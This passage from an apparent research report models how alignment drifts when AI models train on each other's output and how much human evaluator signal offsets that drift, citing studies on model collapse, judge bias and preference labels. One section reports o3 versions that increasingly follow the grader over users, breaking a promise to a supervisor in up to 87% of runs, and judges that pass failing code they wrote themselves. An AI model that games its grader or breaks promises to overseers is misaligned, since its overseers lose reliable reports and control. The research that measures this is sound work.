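| Science model | 3.1 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 2.2 |
| Mathematics model | 1.8 | 1.7 | 1.7 | 2.2 |
| **Llama 3.2 1B, science questions** | | | | |
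| Science model | 2.8 | 2.9 | 2.9 | 3.0 |
| Mathematics model | 3.7 | 4.2 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| **Llama 3.2 1B, mathematics problems** | | | | |
| Science model | 2.0 | 2.5 | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| Mathematics model | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.9 |

Under the averaging rule, models trained only on synthetic data have no anchors and should agree fully. The two models' losses do end up equal or nearly equal on both tasks. The same happened with three Llama models, the third with reasoning questions as its private data. After eight rounds on synthetic data alone, all three had losses of 2.8 on science, 1.4 on mathematics and 2.5 on reasoning. Averaging would produce equal losses, though models with equal losses may still write different text.

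With a synthetic share of 0.5, the specialist usually kept a small advantage on its own task, as expected if its private data act as an anchor, but the other model came close. For example, in the pair of three-billion-parameter models, the science model's loss on mathematics fell from 1.8 to 1.2 over eight rounds, compared with 1.0 for the mathematics specialist. With no synthetic data, models stayed about as good at their own task and mostly got worse at the other model's task.

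Vu and colleagues also compared the models' answers directly, using cosine similarity between numerical representations of the text. For a pair of Llama models, it changed as follows:

| Prompts | Start | Synthetic share 0 | Synthetic share 0.5 | Synthetic share 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science questions | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.88 | 0.86 |
| Mathematics problems | 0.88 | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.94 |
| Public book text | 0.50 | 0.59 | 0.64 | 0.58 |

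Without peer data, the models drifted apart on the private tasks and became more alike only on the public text that both trained on. Sharing output made them more similar on both the private tasks and the public text. If the models behaved like averaging agents, removing the human-made data altogether should have made them more similar than a half-and-half mix of human-made and peer data did, but it did not do so consistently.

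Human-made data did not always help, either. A high share of reference data did not protect a skill that the data did not cover. When the reference data consisted only of books, with no science or mathematics questions, a Llama model's loss on science rose from 2.8 to 4.5 after training only on that data, compared with 3.1 after training only on synthetic data.

### One large share of the data or many small ones

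Averaging also gives no guidance on how many models a population should have. If all the models start in the same place, they should stay there whether there is one or sixteen. Hodel and West (2025), in *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, tested populations of 1, 2, 4 and 16 small language models from two families, OPT-125m and GPT2. They divided a fixed amount of Wikipedia text equally among the models in each population. After every round, they pooled and shuffled the models' output and divided it again for the next round of training. They measured perplexity on held-out human text, where a lower score means better prediction.

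The single model was best at first, since it had 16 times as much data as each member of the largest population. It then deteriorated quickly, while the population of 16 started badly and improved. Averaged over ten rounds, a population of four did best in both families. With a 350-million-parameter version of OPT, the best number was 16. Replacing 10% of the synthetic data with original text reduced the damage, especially for the single model, but had little effect on which number was best.

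Dividing the data makes the models more different, but it also leaves each with less data to train on. Hodel and West ran controls to separate these effects. Two copies trained on the same full dataset deteriorated much as a single model did. Two models trained on different text did better than two trained on the same text, and an OPT model paired with a GPT2 model did better than two models of the same kind. These results suggest that differences between models matter in themselves. But overfitting probably accounts for part of the decline, because an OPT model trained repeatedly on the same real text worsened by a comparable amount on the test set.

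Under the linear rule, a single model that trains only on its own output should not move, so its decline must come from drift. The size of the drift seems to depend on how different the models are. One explanation is that a model learns little from text it could have written itself and mostly reinforces its own errors, whereas a different model's text still contains something new. The experiment also retained some human influence, because the models wrote continuations of the same human-written passages in every round.

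### Models that only converse

Other researchers have fitted opinion-dynamics models to groups of conversing language models. Conversation changes a model's context (the text it sees when it answers) but not its weights, so these studies show how a model responds to its peers' opinions, but not what it would learn from training on them.

In *Characterizing Opinion Evolution of Networked LLMs*, Probine, Bayiz and colleagues (2026) simulated groups of 30 agents that ran on Llama 3.1, Qwen3 or Gemma 3 and exchanged posts about climate change, vaccines or gun control. They gave each agent a starting opinion and scored its posts from −1 to 1. They compared eight rules for how opinions change, with different combinations of averaging, attachment to starting opinions, extra weight for like-minded neighbours, and a pull towards a fixed opinion that depended on the model and topic.

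Including the pull towards a fixed opinion helped most, reducing the error in predicting the group's mean opinion by up to 88%. Attachment to starting opinions hardly helped, and its fitted weight never exceeded 0.04. In several cases, rules with no social influence predicted best. For Qwen3 on gun control, the fitted rule gives starting opinions no weight, so it would bring all 30 agents to an opinion of about 0.64 wherever they started.

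In Friedkin and Johnsen's terms, the fixed opinion u_i comes from the model's earlier training rather than from the agent's starting position. It acts like a stubborn agent inside every model, but it is not human-anchored in the way a current evaluator can be. It stays fixed only while the model's weights do, so mutual training changes it.

The size of the pull may partly reflect the set-up, because Probine and colleagues reminded agents of their assigned stance whenever the agents wrote a post. They note that the fitted pull may include effects of the prompts and of how they measured opinions. They tested each fit on only eight sets of starting conditions.

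The result was different when models had no prior opinion on the topic. In *Opinion dynamics and mutual influence with LLM agents through dialog simulation* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), groups of five agents discussed a fictional person called Noah for 20 rounds. DeepSeek V3 agents followed the DeGroot rule almost exactly, with a total squared error of 0.009, while Mistral Large agents had the worst fit, at 1.1. But the agents were prompted to combine the others' messages with their own previous opinions, which is close to telling them to average. The error is also not scaled to how much opinions moved, so a group that agrees early can score well under almost any averaging rule. Together, the two studies suggest that models average most readily when they have little opinion of their own, and that conversation is therefore a poor guide to training on contested values.

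### Where averaging holds and where it fails

Averaging probably describes a model's values, such as how often it refuses borderline requests, better than it describes its abilities. This is an inference from how outputs and image features converged, because none of the training experiments measured refusals or any other value.

Abilities behave differently, because a mix can preserve the better source. A model that perfectly reproduces an equal mix of two sources gives any text at least half the probability that the better source gives it. This adds at most 0.69 to the loss for the whole text, and very little per word if the text is long. This limit helps explain how the science models came so close to the mathematics specialists instead of ending up midway between good and bad. Mixing alone can therefore hardly explain why the Llama specialist's loss on mathematics rose from 1.2 to 1.9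 when it trained only on synthetic data. Errors that build up over repeated copying are a more likely cause.

Anchors keep models apart when each model has different human data, as in the experiments with specialists, and keep the population from drifting when all the models share the same data. The second effect is consistent with Wei and colleagues' finding that image quality was better when a smaller share of the data was synthetic.

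The rule fails most seriously when a model magnifies errors. In their two-dimensional experiment, Wei and colleagues connected three fairly stable models to a generative adversarial network (GAN), which was less stable in their tests. When the GAN took a direct part in strong feedback cycles, all four models got worse and their results varied more between runs. The damage was smaller in a similar network of models where the GAN was less involved. Connecting an unstable model to more stable ones can therefore dilute its errors, as in the linear calculation, or spread them to the whole population.

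## How much anchored feedback offsets drift

A single evaluator can align a whole connected population only if there is no drift. If peer training adds even a small bias in the same direction every round, the population settles where the evaluators' corrections cancel the bias, which may be far from the target. This report derives the formulas for that distance from the linear rule rather than taking them from a published paper, and they hold only to the extent that training behaves like averaging.

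### The share needed to hold drift to a limit

Suppose every model has the same anchor share h and the same target a, and each round of peer-supplied signal arrives shifted by the drift b. The update becomes

x_i(t+1) = (1 − h) × (sum_j w_ij x_j(t) + b) + h a

If all the models have the same alignment error e, averaging over peers leaves it unchanged, and the next round's error is (1 − h)(e + b). At the convergence point the error stays the same from one round to the next, so e = (1 − h)(e + b), which gives

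e = (1 − h)b / h

To keep this error at or below a tolerance ε, the anchor share must satisfy

h ≥ b / (b + ε)

If all models have the same anchor share h, the minimum h depends only on the ratio of drift to tolerance, not on the number of models or how they are linked. If each round of peer signal adds one percentage point to the refusal rate and the developer can accept a ten-point error, h must be at least 1/11, or about 9%. If the developer can accept only a one-point error, h must be at least 1/2, or 50%.

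The next table assumes a drift of one point per round and models that start exactly on target.

| Anchor share h | Error after 10 rounds | Lasting error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 5.9 | 9 |
| 0.05 | 7.6 | 19 |
| 0.01 | 9.5 | 99 |
| 0 | 10 | no limit |

A refusal rate cannot be 99 points above a target of 20. An entry like that means the models end up near the edge of the scale, where the linear rule no longer applies.

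After ten rounds (the middle column), a population with an anchor share of 0.01 looks almost the same as one with no human signal, and even a share of 0.1 removes less than half of the accumulated drift. A short experiment can therefore make a useful anchor look worthless or a dangerous drift look tolerable.

### From a share to a number of evaluators

The share turns into a head count only if we know how much each evaluator counts. Suppose each of N models gives equal weight to its N − 1 peers and to M evaluators. Then h = M/(N − 1 + M), the lasting error is (N − 1)b/M, and keeping it within ε requires

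M ≥ (N − 1)b / ε

With b = 0.01 and ε = 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, a population of 20 models needs 2 evaluators and a population of 1,000 needs 100. Without drift, one evaluator would be enough for either population.

The required share is about 9% in both populations. Two evaluators could therefore also hold 1,000 models to this limit if each evaluator's feedback counted as much as that of 50 models, but the population would then depend on the judgement of very few people.

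### Counting the steps back to an anchor

When anchor shares differ, the random walk that traces a model's position back to its sources also gives its error. Each step of the walk is one transfer of signal between models, and each transfer adds b. A model's lasting error is therefore b × T_i, where T_i is the expected number of peer steps before the walk from model i reaches an anchor:

T_i = (1 − h_i) × (1 + sum_j w_ij T_j)

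In the earlier example of three models with anchor shares of 0.4, 0.2 and zero, T is 3.1, 3.8 and 4.4. A drift of one point per round would leave the models at refusal rates of 23.1, 23.8 and 24.4 instead of 20. The model with no evaluators does only slightly worse than the others because its peers get feedback directly from evaluators.

Models may also add different biases. Each contributes its own bias multiplied by the expected number of steps the walk takes from that model, so biases in opposite directions partly cancel. Suppose 20 well-mixed models have independent biases with a typical size of one point. Their average bias will typically be about 0.22 points, which at an anchor share of 0.01 still produces a lasting error of about 22 points. With 1,000 such models, the lasting error would be about 3 points. Adding models reduces the error from biases specific to one model, but not the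 error from a bias they all share.

### Where to place an evaluator

Suppose 20 models share one evaluator, who supplies half of one model's training signal. The other 19 get no direct human signal. The models' errors depend heavily on how the models are connected and on which one the evaluator helps train.

| Network and position of the evaluator | Error of the anchored model | Largest error | Average error |
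|---|---|---|---|
| All 20 mix equally, any model | 20b | 40b | 39b |
| Line, model at one end | 38b | 399b | 275.5b |
| Line, tenth model | 19b | 119b | 81b |
| Star, central model | 2b | 3b | 2.95b |
| Star, outer model | 38b | 76b | 74.05b |

In the line, each model learns equally from its immediate neighbours. In the star, the outer models learn only from the central one, which learns equally from all of them. With a drift of 0.1 points per round, the model at the far end of the line would be almost 40 points off target, while no model in the star with an anchored centre would be off by more than 0.3 points.

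If the developers instead spread the same human signal evenly, giving each model a share of 0.025, every model would have an error of 39b in any of these networks. This takes the same number of labels if the models train on equal amounts of data. Spreading the signal is safer when nobody knows the network, because it avoids the risk of anchoring the wrong model. Where many developers visibly train on one leading model, concentrating human feedback on that model is far more effective.

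Hunter and Zaman studied the choice of positions theoretically, asking which followers a stubborn agent with an extreme opinion should acquire, given a limited number, to shift the network's mean opinion most. They proved that the mean is a monotone and submodular function of the set of followers, meaning that adding a follower never reduces the effect, and a given follower never adds more to a larger set than to a smaller one it contains. A greedy method, which picks the best follower one at a time, therefore achieves at least 1 − 1/e of the optimum, or about 63%.

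Hunter and Zaman's model has no drift, but drift can be treated as a limiting case, because a constant push of b acts like a stubborn agent at a very large distance D with a very small weight b/D. Diminishing returns therefore also apply to the total alignment error, and greedy placement of evaluators achieves at least 63% of the best possible reduction, provided that every model already has some chain to an anchor. The guarantee doesn't cover a developer trying to bring as many models as possible within a fixed tolerance. Hunter and Zaman could not prove a bound for the corresponding problem of pushing as many members as possible past a threshold.

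For networks of hundreds of thousands of people, each greedy choice could take days, so they considered only candidates with high "harmonic influence centrality", which is the change in everyone else's average opinion when one member becomes stubborn and switches their opinion from 0 to 1. A population of 20 models is small enough to compare every position directly, if the links between them are known.

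### Errors without a direction

Some errors have no preferred direction, for example those that come from training on a limited sample of labels. Let a random error with variance σ² enter every round, either in a single model or in the same way across the population. The variance V of the alignment error settles where V = (1 − h)²V + σ², so

V = σ² / (h(2 − h))

If the typical random error is one point per round, the typical lasting error is 2.3 points at an anchor share of 0.1 and 7.1 points at 0.01. A drift of one point per round would produce lasting errors of 9 and 99 points at the same anchor shares. With no anchoring (h = 0), the variance of the random error grows by σ² every round without limit. The typical random error then grows with the square root of the number of rounds, while the error from drift grows in proportion to the number of rounds.

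Random errors do even less harm when they are independent across models, because the models average them out. In a well-mixed group of 20 with an anchor share of 0.01, the typical error would be 1.9 points instead of 7.1. So when human signal is scarce, a small consistent bias is more dangerous than much larger random errors.

Hunter and Zaman also found a way to eliminate this noise. In their model, people post noisy but unbiased versions of their opinions, and the variance vanishes if everyone gives less weight to new posts over time, as long as the weight doesn't fall too quickly. Weights proportional to 1/t satisfy their conditions. The training equivalent would be to make smaller updates in later rounds. This would not remove drift, because it shrinks the human signal and the biased peer signal by the same proportion. It would also make the models slower to follow changes in what people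 want.

### Judges that favour their own kind of answer

Studies of model judges don't directly report how large b is in practice, because they measure bias in a single round of judging and in other units. They do help distinguish biases that would accumulate from those that would fade.

The most recent measurements of self-preference come from medicine. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen answer 620 questions from practising physicians. Each model then ranked all eight answers without being told which model wrote them. To separate favouritism from answer quality, the researchers compared the rank each judge gave its own answer with the average rank the other seven gave it. All eight judges ranked their own answers higher than the others did, by 1.22 places on average, ranging from 0.32 for Qwen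 3.8 27B to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Telling the judges which model wrote each answer reduced this preference by only 0.09 places, so they were probably responding to features of the text rather than the label.

Judges also favour answers from other models in their own family. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) tested four older open-weight families, with judges that never saw their own output. An answer received 6.7 percentage points more support from a judge in its own family than from the other judges. The effect remained when the researchers controlled for human opinions of which answer was better. Text from a judge's own family was also about twice as predictable to that judge per word fragment. Accounting for predictability reduced the estimated family effect by 61%, which fits the idea that judges favour familiar text but does not prove it.

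As a rough example of what this might do in training, suppose two families refuse borderline requests at rates 20 points apart, and a developer keeps the answers that a judge from one family prefers. A 6.7-point shift in win rates would move the average refusal rate of the kept answers by about 1.3 points. This effect shrinks as the families' refusal rates converge and disappears when they match. Self-preference of this kind therefore acts more like a change in the peer weights than like a constant b. It gives some models more influence over where the population ends up.

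A preference shared by all the judges would keep pushing the models in the same direction. Length may be one such preference. Ansari and colleagues found that doubling an answer's length was associated with a rank 1.31 places better, after they accounted for the question, the judge, the model that wrote the answer and its position in the list. If every judge rewards answers somewhat longer than those the models now write, agreement among the models won't prevent drift toward longer answers. But longer medical answers may actually be better. The physicians' review that could settle this was incomplete, so the study compares the judges only with one another.

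The bias is easier to identify as error when a program can check the answer. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, gave judges yes-or-no criteria such as whether code passes a test. 97% of GPT-5's verdicts were correct, but it was 20 times as likely to pass failing code when it had written the code itself as when an unrelated model had. On HealthBench, a medical benchmark with more subjective criteria, GPT-5 overrated itself by 4.6 points out of 100 and the small Gemma 3 4B overrated itself by almost 11, relative to a majority vote of five model judges. The researchers expect self-preference to make training on such verdicts degenerate faster, but they did not test this.

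Some judges underrate themselves. Gemma 3 12B did so by about two points in the same comparison, and *UDA* (2025) reports self-preference ranging from −38% to +90% among judges on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult questions. Biases that vary this much should partly cancel in a mixed panel. Pombal and colleagues found that a majority vote of five model families showed less self-preference than single judges, but still showed some.

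Mutual training may weaken this remedy, because it makes the judges related. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained small student models on answers from GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 or Llama 3.3, then used the same three models as judges. Their leakage score measures how far each judge's win rate for its own student exceeds the average win rate that student gets from the two judges being compared. The score was 23.6% for students of GPT-4o and Gemini built on Mistral 7B. It fell to 8.9% when the judge was another model from the teacher's series, and to 2.8% when the judge came from a different series by the same company. But it was close to zero for students of GPT-4o and Llama.

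The score rose with the share of the teacher's text in the training data, and there was no threshold below which it disappeared. It was much lower, at 5.2%, when students learned from the teacher's preference labels instead of its answers. When models all train on one another's text, a panel of models from several companies may therefore provide fewer independent opinions than it appears to.

Some judging errors are closer to noise. In Awuni and colleagues' experiment, 55.4% of verdicts changed when the two answers swapped places, mostly because judges tended to choose whichever came first. A pipeline that always lists one model's answer first would therefore consistently favour that model. Randomising the order turns this bias into random error, which the anchors can contain much more easily.

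### Training that follows the grader

The drift formulas treat b as fixed, but training may change how strongly a model responds to its grader's biases. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) looked for such a change in four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different points of a reinforcement learning run. In this kind of training, a grader scores the model's output and training makes high-scoring output more likely. The run was aimed at capabilities and included no safety training.

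A model that does what its developers want behaves the same as one that does what its grader rewards, as long as the developers and the grader agree. To tell the two kinds of model apart, the researchers changed a model's beliefs about who prefers what. They fine-tuned one copy on thousands of invented documents in which, for example, the grader prefers single quotation marks in code and users prefer double ones, and another copy on documents with the preferences reversed. The difference in behaviour between the copies shows whose preference the model follows.

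Across 14 coding evaluations, later versions sided more with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU law. This increase was clear on two of the four main evaluations and mixed on the other two. Results changed comparatively little over the run when the documents set two of the other authorities against each other, so later versions had not simply become more responsive to authorities in general.

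The same method gave larger differences on honesty. In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and could finish the job only by breaking the promise.

| Version of o3 | Promises broken, grader believed to reward finishing | Promises broken, grader believed to reward honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

These percentages suggest how b could rise during training, although they are not values of b and the experiment had no population of peers. A model that learns to seek out whatever a slightly biased grader rewards may go further in the direction of that bias than the grader's own behaviour does. If b rose from one point to two, the anchor share needed for a tolerance of ten points would rise from 9% to 17%, so a share that was sufficient early in training might not be later.

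The table also shows that when the late version believed the grader rewarded honesty, it broke fewer promises than the early one. A tendency to follow the grader also makes a good human-anchored grader more effective, as long as the model believes that this grader is scoring it. It is much less certain what the model would do if it expected a different grader, or none.

### An experiment with accumulating bias

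*Bayesian Belief Layer for Controllable Opinion Dynamics in LLM Agents* (Akbar, Platnick and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing the formulas. The researchers had agents debate rail and roads in a fictional town, and stored each agent's opinion as a number outside the language model. One call to the model turned the speaker's number into a comment, and another turned the comment back into a number for the listeners. A fixed rule then updated the listeners' opinions. By recording both numbers, the researchers could see how each model distorted the opinions it passed on.

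They ran groups of 20 agents on each of four models. When the agents were almost free to follow one another, they should have converged near their initial average of 0.50. GPT-5.4 agents did, and GPT-5.4-mini agents ended at 0.44. Both models exaggerated opinions in both directions, so their errors largely cancelled. Claude Sonnet 4.6 exaggerated only opinions on the roads side, and its agents ended at 0.15. Llama 4 Scout shifted every opinion towards roads, and its agents ended at 0.01. They were nearly unanimous in a view that hardly any of them would have reached without the distortion.

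In a second condition, some agents started with opinions at the two extremes and held strongly to them, while the rest held weakly to theirs. The final opinions stayed close to the Friedkin-Johnsen prediction on all four models, with R² between 0.93 and 0.99. This condition tests whether anchors can contain the bias that language models add when they pass opinions on. It does not show that language models average opinions, because the researchers programmed the update rule to do so. The experiment also involved no training, and the anchors were the agents' own starting opinions, not human evaluators.

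The sizes of the effects fit the drift formula. By the paper's equations, the almost free agents kept a long-run weight of about 3% on their initial opinions. At that anchor share, a steady bias produces a lasting error about 33 times its size, so a misreading of only 0.015 per comment would be enough to move a group from 0.50 to 0.01. In the second condition, even the more pliable agents kept a weight of 23% on their initial opinions, and the same misreading could move them by at most 0.05.

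## What training experiments show about the human share

With a constant drift b, the alignment error settles after many rounds at (1 − h)b/h, which falls steeply as the anchor share h rises from zero, and then slowly. After one round, models that started on target have an error of (1 − h)b, which falls linearly as h rises. So the number of rounds in an experiment determines which curve its results should follow.

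Most of the experiments measure text quality or accuracy rather than values. Many vary the reference share, which corresponds to h only if the reference data reflect what people want.

### Collapse, and whether to keep the old data

Interest in the human share began with model collapse, the deterioration of models trained repeatedly on model output. In 2023, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues found that adding back a little of the original data each round slowed the decline but did not prevent it, according to Wang, Niu and Li's *Can Generative Artificial Intelligence Survive Data Contamination?* (2026). The same year, Quentin Bertrand and colleagues showed that keeping a large enough proportion of the original data could prevent collapse. Alemohammad and colleagues concluded that quality or diversity declines unless each generation gets enough fresh real data, according to a summary in *Technohybridism*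 (2026).

Many early experiments discarded the old data in each round. In 2024, Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues argued that this was unrealistic, and that models avoid collapse if synthetic data accumulate alongside the original data. But Martínez and colleagues had already found that performance declined when they kept the original data and repeatedly added synthetic data.

A simple calculation suggests how both results could hold. Suppose each model estimates one number, such as a refusal rate, from a batch of data, with a sampling variance of v. If each new batch replaces the last, the variance after k batches is kv. If the batches accumulate, the kth batch makes up only 1/k of the data, and the variance is v(1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …), which never exceeds π²v/6, or about 1.64v. The same constant, π²/6, appears in the title of *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse*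 (2024), which studies accumulating data.

Accumulation is less effective against drift. If each synthetic batch adds a bias of b, the error after k batches is b(1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/k). That is 1.9b after 10 batches, 4.2b after 100 and 6.5b after 1,000. With replacement, the error would be 9b, 99b and 999b. Accumulation greatly slows drift, but the error has no upper limit, because the original human data shrink to 1/k of the pool. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) treats the model's parameters as taking a random walk, and finds that sample sizes must grow faster to prevent collapse when the estimates are biased than when they are unbiased.

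### How 1% synthetic data can count as collapse

Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, made the most pessimistic claim in this debate, that even 1% synthetic data can cause collapse. They meant something specific by the word: a model has collapsed if larger training sets no longer improve it. For linear regression with many more examples than parameters, they derived

test error ≈ σ²d/n + p²c²

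Here n is the number of examples, d the number of parameters, σ² the noise in the labels, p the synthetic share and c² the average squared gap between synthetic and real labels. Adding data shrinks the first term but not the second.

With p = 1 − h, the second term is the square of (1 − h)c, which is the linear rule's error after one round with drift c. At a synthetic share of 1%, the lasting gap is 1% of c. With 100 parameters and σ and c both equal to one, the second term becomes the larger part of the error only beyond a million examples, compared with 400 at a synthetic share of 50%. The theorem therefore doesn't contradict the claim that a small human share removes most of a long-run error. It applies to a single round and uses a standard of success under which any lasting error is a failure.

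The result also changes when the generator keeps learning from real data. Suppose each round's model produces the next round's synthetic data, and every round includes fresh real data. Applying the formula repeatedly gives a long-run error of σ²d/n divided by h(2 − h), which is the linear rule's result for errors without a direction. At h = 0.1, this error is 5.3 times the error from a single round on real data alone, but more data can still reduce it. If a bias recurred in every round, there would again be a floor below which more data could not reduce the error.

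As the theory predicted, small networks trained on images of handwritten digits improved more slowly and then stopped improving as the synthetic share rose. The evidence from language models is weaker. Dohmatob and colleagues trained a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 model on simple children's stories mixed with stories generated by a model of the same size. Moderate synthetic shares delayed its improvement. The researchers expected it to plateau eventually but did not show that it did.

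### Fresh human data in every round

In the most direct recent test, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a language model with 125 million parameters on Wikipedia text for 50 rounds. Each round used 1,024 blocks of text. New human-written text made up 0%, 10% or 100% of the blocks, and the previous round's model generated the rest. With no human text, the variety of the output fell almost to zero and the model became worse at predicting held-out text. With 10%, variety stayed close to its level with 100%, and predictions were still improving at the end.

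This result fits the predicted curve. Under the linear rule, 50 rounds at h = 0.1 bring a model more than 99% of the way to its convergence point, so the test was long enough. But three human shares are too few to establish the curve's shape, and none was between zero and 10%, where the formula predicts the largest changes. The model with 10% human text was also trained on about five million words and word fragments of new human writing over the run, so part of its improvement may come from extra data rather than anchoring.

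The same paper proves a less reassuring result about data that accumulate. If a model's error on clean data falls as n^(−p), where p is now a learning rate, not a synthetic share, then its error after t rounds falls as t^(−p) or t^(−h), whichever is slower. Halving the error may require 1,024 times as many rounds at h = 0.1 and four times as many at h = 0.5, because old synthetic data stay in the pool and continue to slow the model's improvement.

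The linear rule gives the same rate for a growing pool, and with constant drift the error still settles at (1 − h)b/h. The theorem has no lasting error because it assumes the model's fitting error vanishes as data grow. Wang and colleagues also note that the theory does not directly cover likelihood-based training, the usual method for language models.

Other results suggest that a small share may not always be enough. *Preventing Model Collapse* (2026) proves that training stays within a bounded region when the ratio of human to synthetic data exceeds a threshold. Under the linear rule, any positive share bounds the error. A threshold makes sense if retraining magnifies disturbances, because the human data then have to counteract the magnification too.

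An adequate average can also hide damage to a small group. In *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration*, Zhang, Du and Luhan (2026) trained image generators on pictures of clothing and bags for six rounds. A classifier still labelled more than a fifth of the output as bags, but the most typical bags had fallen to 57% of their original share.

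In a simpler test with two-dimensional points, each round used 128 examples, including 40 fresh real ones, and the rare group made up 5% of the real distribution. With noise added to the synthetic examples, the model lost more than half of the rare group's core in about 26% of runs. Concentrating the same total variance in a quarter of the synthetic examples raised this to 52%. The noise pushed common examples across the boundary into the rare group while scattering the typical rare examples, so a simple count of the group didn't reveal the loss. A population of language models could similarly keep its average refusal rate on target while its handling of one rare kind of request got worse.

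### A little human data in a single round

*A Little Human Data Goes A Long Way* (Ashok and May, 2024) tested far more shares, but in only one round. Ashok and May fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on eight fact-checking and question-answering datasets, replacing human-written examples with ones from GPT-3.5 Turbo while keeping the total number fixed. The table gives their question-answering results in BLEU, which measures the overlap between a model's answer and a human reference answer.

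| Human share | 100% | 75% | 50% | 25% | 10% | 0% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoQA (conversation) | 47.9 | 44.1 | 38.7 | 46.4 | 44.5 | 18.2 |
| FairytaleQA (children's stories) | 39.3 | 40.0 | 39.2 | 39.7 | 38.1 | 30.1 |
| QAConv (emails and discussions) | 35.1 | 33.5 | 33.1 | 34.2 | 34.8 | 30.2 |
| ROPES (applying a passage to a new case) | 67.0 | 67.2 | 63.1 | 67.4 | 71.0 | 62.1 |

The first 10% of human data accounts for nearly all the benefit. In a test of small shares with 5,000 training examples, 125 human examples raised the average score over three runs from 19.1 to 38.4 on CoQA and from 59.6 to 69.5 on ROPES. Doubling the human examples to 250 brought no consistent gain beyond that.

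Drift cannot have produced this pattern, although it closely resembles the long-run curve for drift. Nothing accumulated, because the training data came from a fixed generator and the model trained once. The linear rule predicts a straight line here. More likely, a few examples teach the model the conventions of a dataset. For example, the synthetic answers tended to be longer than the human ones, and BLEU penalises such differences.

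A further test supports this explanation. When Ashok and May trained on two fact-checking datasets and tested on a third, accuracy declined steadily as the human share fell, in a pattern much closer to a straight line. On FEVER, a set of claims about Wikipedia articles, accuracy was 83.0% with only human data, 80.6% at a human share of 75%, 79.2% at 50%, 78.9% at 25% and 76.0% with none. The steep early gain may reflect familiarity with the test's format, so it would be risky to expect the same gain for values that must carry over to new situations.

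The value of a human example also varied greatly by task. Adding 200 human examples typically helped as much as adding about 17,000 synthetic ones on WANLI, a dataset of logical inferences, but only as much as adding 237 on FEVER, where performance had nearly levelled off.

### When people label a small part of the preferences

Preference labels are closer to the human signal in the update rule. *RLTHF* (Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) combined AI and human labels on two datasets, HH-RLHF (assistant conversations) and TL;DR (summaries). GPT-4o first labelled every pair of answers. The researchers trained a grader on these labels, then looked for pairs on which the grader was unsure or disagreed with GPT-4o's label. People relabelled a selection of these pairs, and the researchers trained a new grader. They repeated this process several times.

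The final grader labelled the whole dataset, and a language model was trained on those labels. The table shows how often Claude 3.5 Sonnet preferred the trained model's answers to those of the model before preference training.

| Source of labels | Conversations | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o, with 6–7% human labels chosen at random | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| RLTHF, with 6–7% targeted human labels | 58.1% | 62.3% |
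| Human only | 55.7% | 60.2% |

RLTHF raised its grader's agreement with human preferences from 74.7% to 89.6% on conversations and from 78.8% to 88.0% on summaries. Targeted labels beat a full set of human labels in the final comparison, which Xu and colleagues attribute to noise in the human datasets. But the judge was a language model, so the result does not show that people would prefer the answers.

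The 6% is also not an anchor share of 0.06. RLTHF used a quarter of the dataset, where these labels covered 24% of the pairs, and repeated the human-labelled pairs to give them more weight. Several tests used four copies of each, in which case human labels would make up at least 56% of the grader's training examples. The grader then supplied all the labels for the language model. RLTHF therefore saves human work mainly by giving a few labels a large weight, whereas the random labels had a weight of only 6% or 7%.

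In an ablation, the researchers removed parts of the method to measure their effect. On conversations, five iterations without any human labels left agreement at 75.7%. Adding targeted human labels, but without repeating them or filtering out doubtful AI labels, gave only 75.8%, compared with 87.7% for the full method. The researchers didn't test randomly chosen labels with the same repetition and filtering, so the experiment doesn't show how much targeting contributed to the full method.

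*Human or Synthetic?* (2026) compared human and synthetic preference data at equal budgets, using small models from three families. Synthetic labels improved the models cheaply but soon stopped helping. Human labels needed more than ten times the budget to match or exceed them on helpfulness, and did not catch up on summaries at any budget tested. Splitting the budget between the two did not combine their strengths. The quality of human data also varied widely by source, so a larger anchor share can make results worse if the new labels are poor.

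### Why the choice of items can matter more than the share

A human label changes the training signal only where it differs from the label it replaces. If GPT-4o is wrong on a quarter of 10,000 pairs, 600 human labels placed at random correct about 150 errors and raise agreement from 75% to 76.5%. If all 600 fall on errors, agreement rises to 81%. Any further gain has to come from a grader that applies the corrections to similar pairs, or from filtering out other bad labels.

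The same reasoning applies to drift. Suppose a tenth of requests have a drift of two points per round and the rest have none. If human signal is spread evenly at a share of 0.1, the lasting error on the affected requests is 18 points. Concentrating half as much human signal on those requests gives them a local anchor share of 0.5 and reduces the error to two points.

The affected requests are hard to find. RLTHF flags labels that do not fit the pattern the grader has learned. But if all the AI labels favour longer answers, that preference becomes part of the pattern, and the affected pairs look easy. Xu and colleagues guard against broad misalignment by having people check a sample of the easy pairs, less than 0.1% of the data. A developer would need a larger random sample to catch subtler shared biases. Requests with no human signal would also have an anchor share of zero, so even a tiny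 drift on them could grow unchecked.

Newer work studies how to choose the items that humans judge. *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment* (2025) found that adaptive selection inferred preferences better than random selection when human labels were scarce. In *Labels or Preferences?* (2026), Dong, Hou and colleagues learn how to divide a fixed budget between correct answers and human judgements of AI answers. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026) uses human feedback for selected comparisons and AI labels for the rest. It evaluates how well the outcome serves different kinds of users, because a selection that improves average accuracy can still neglect some of them.

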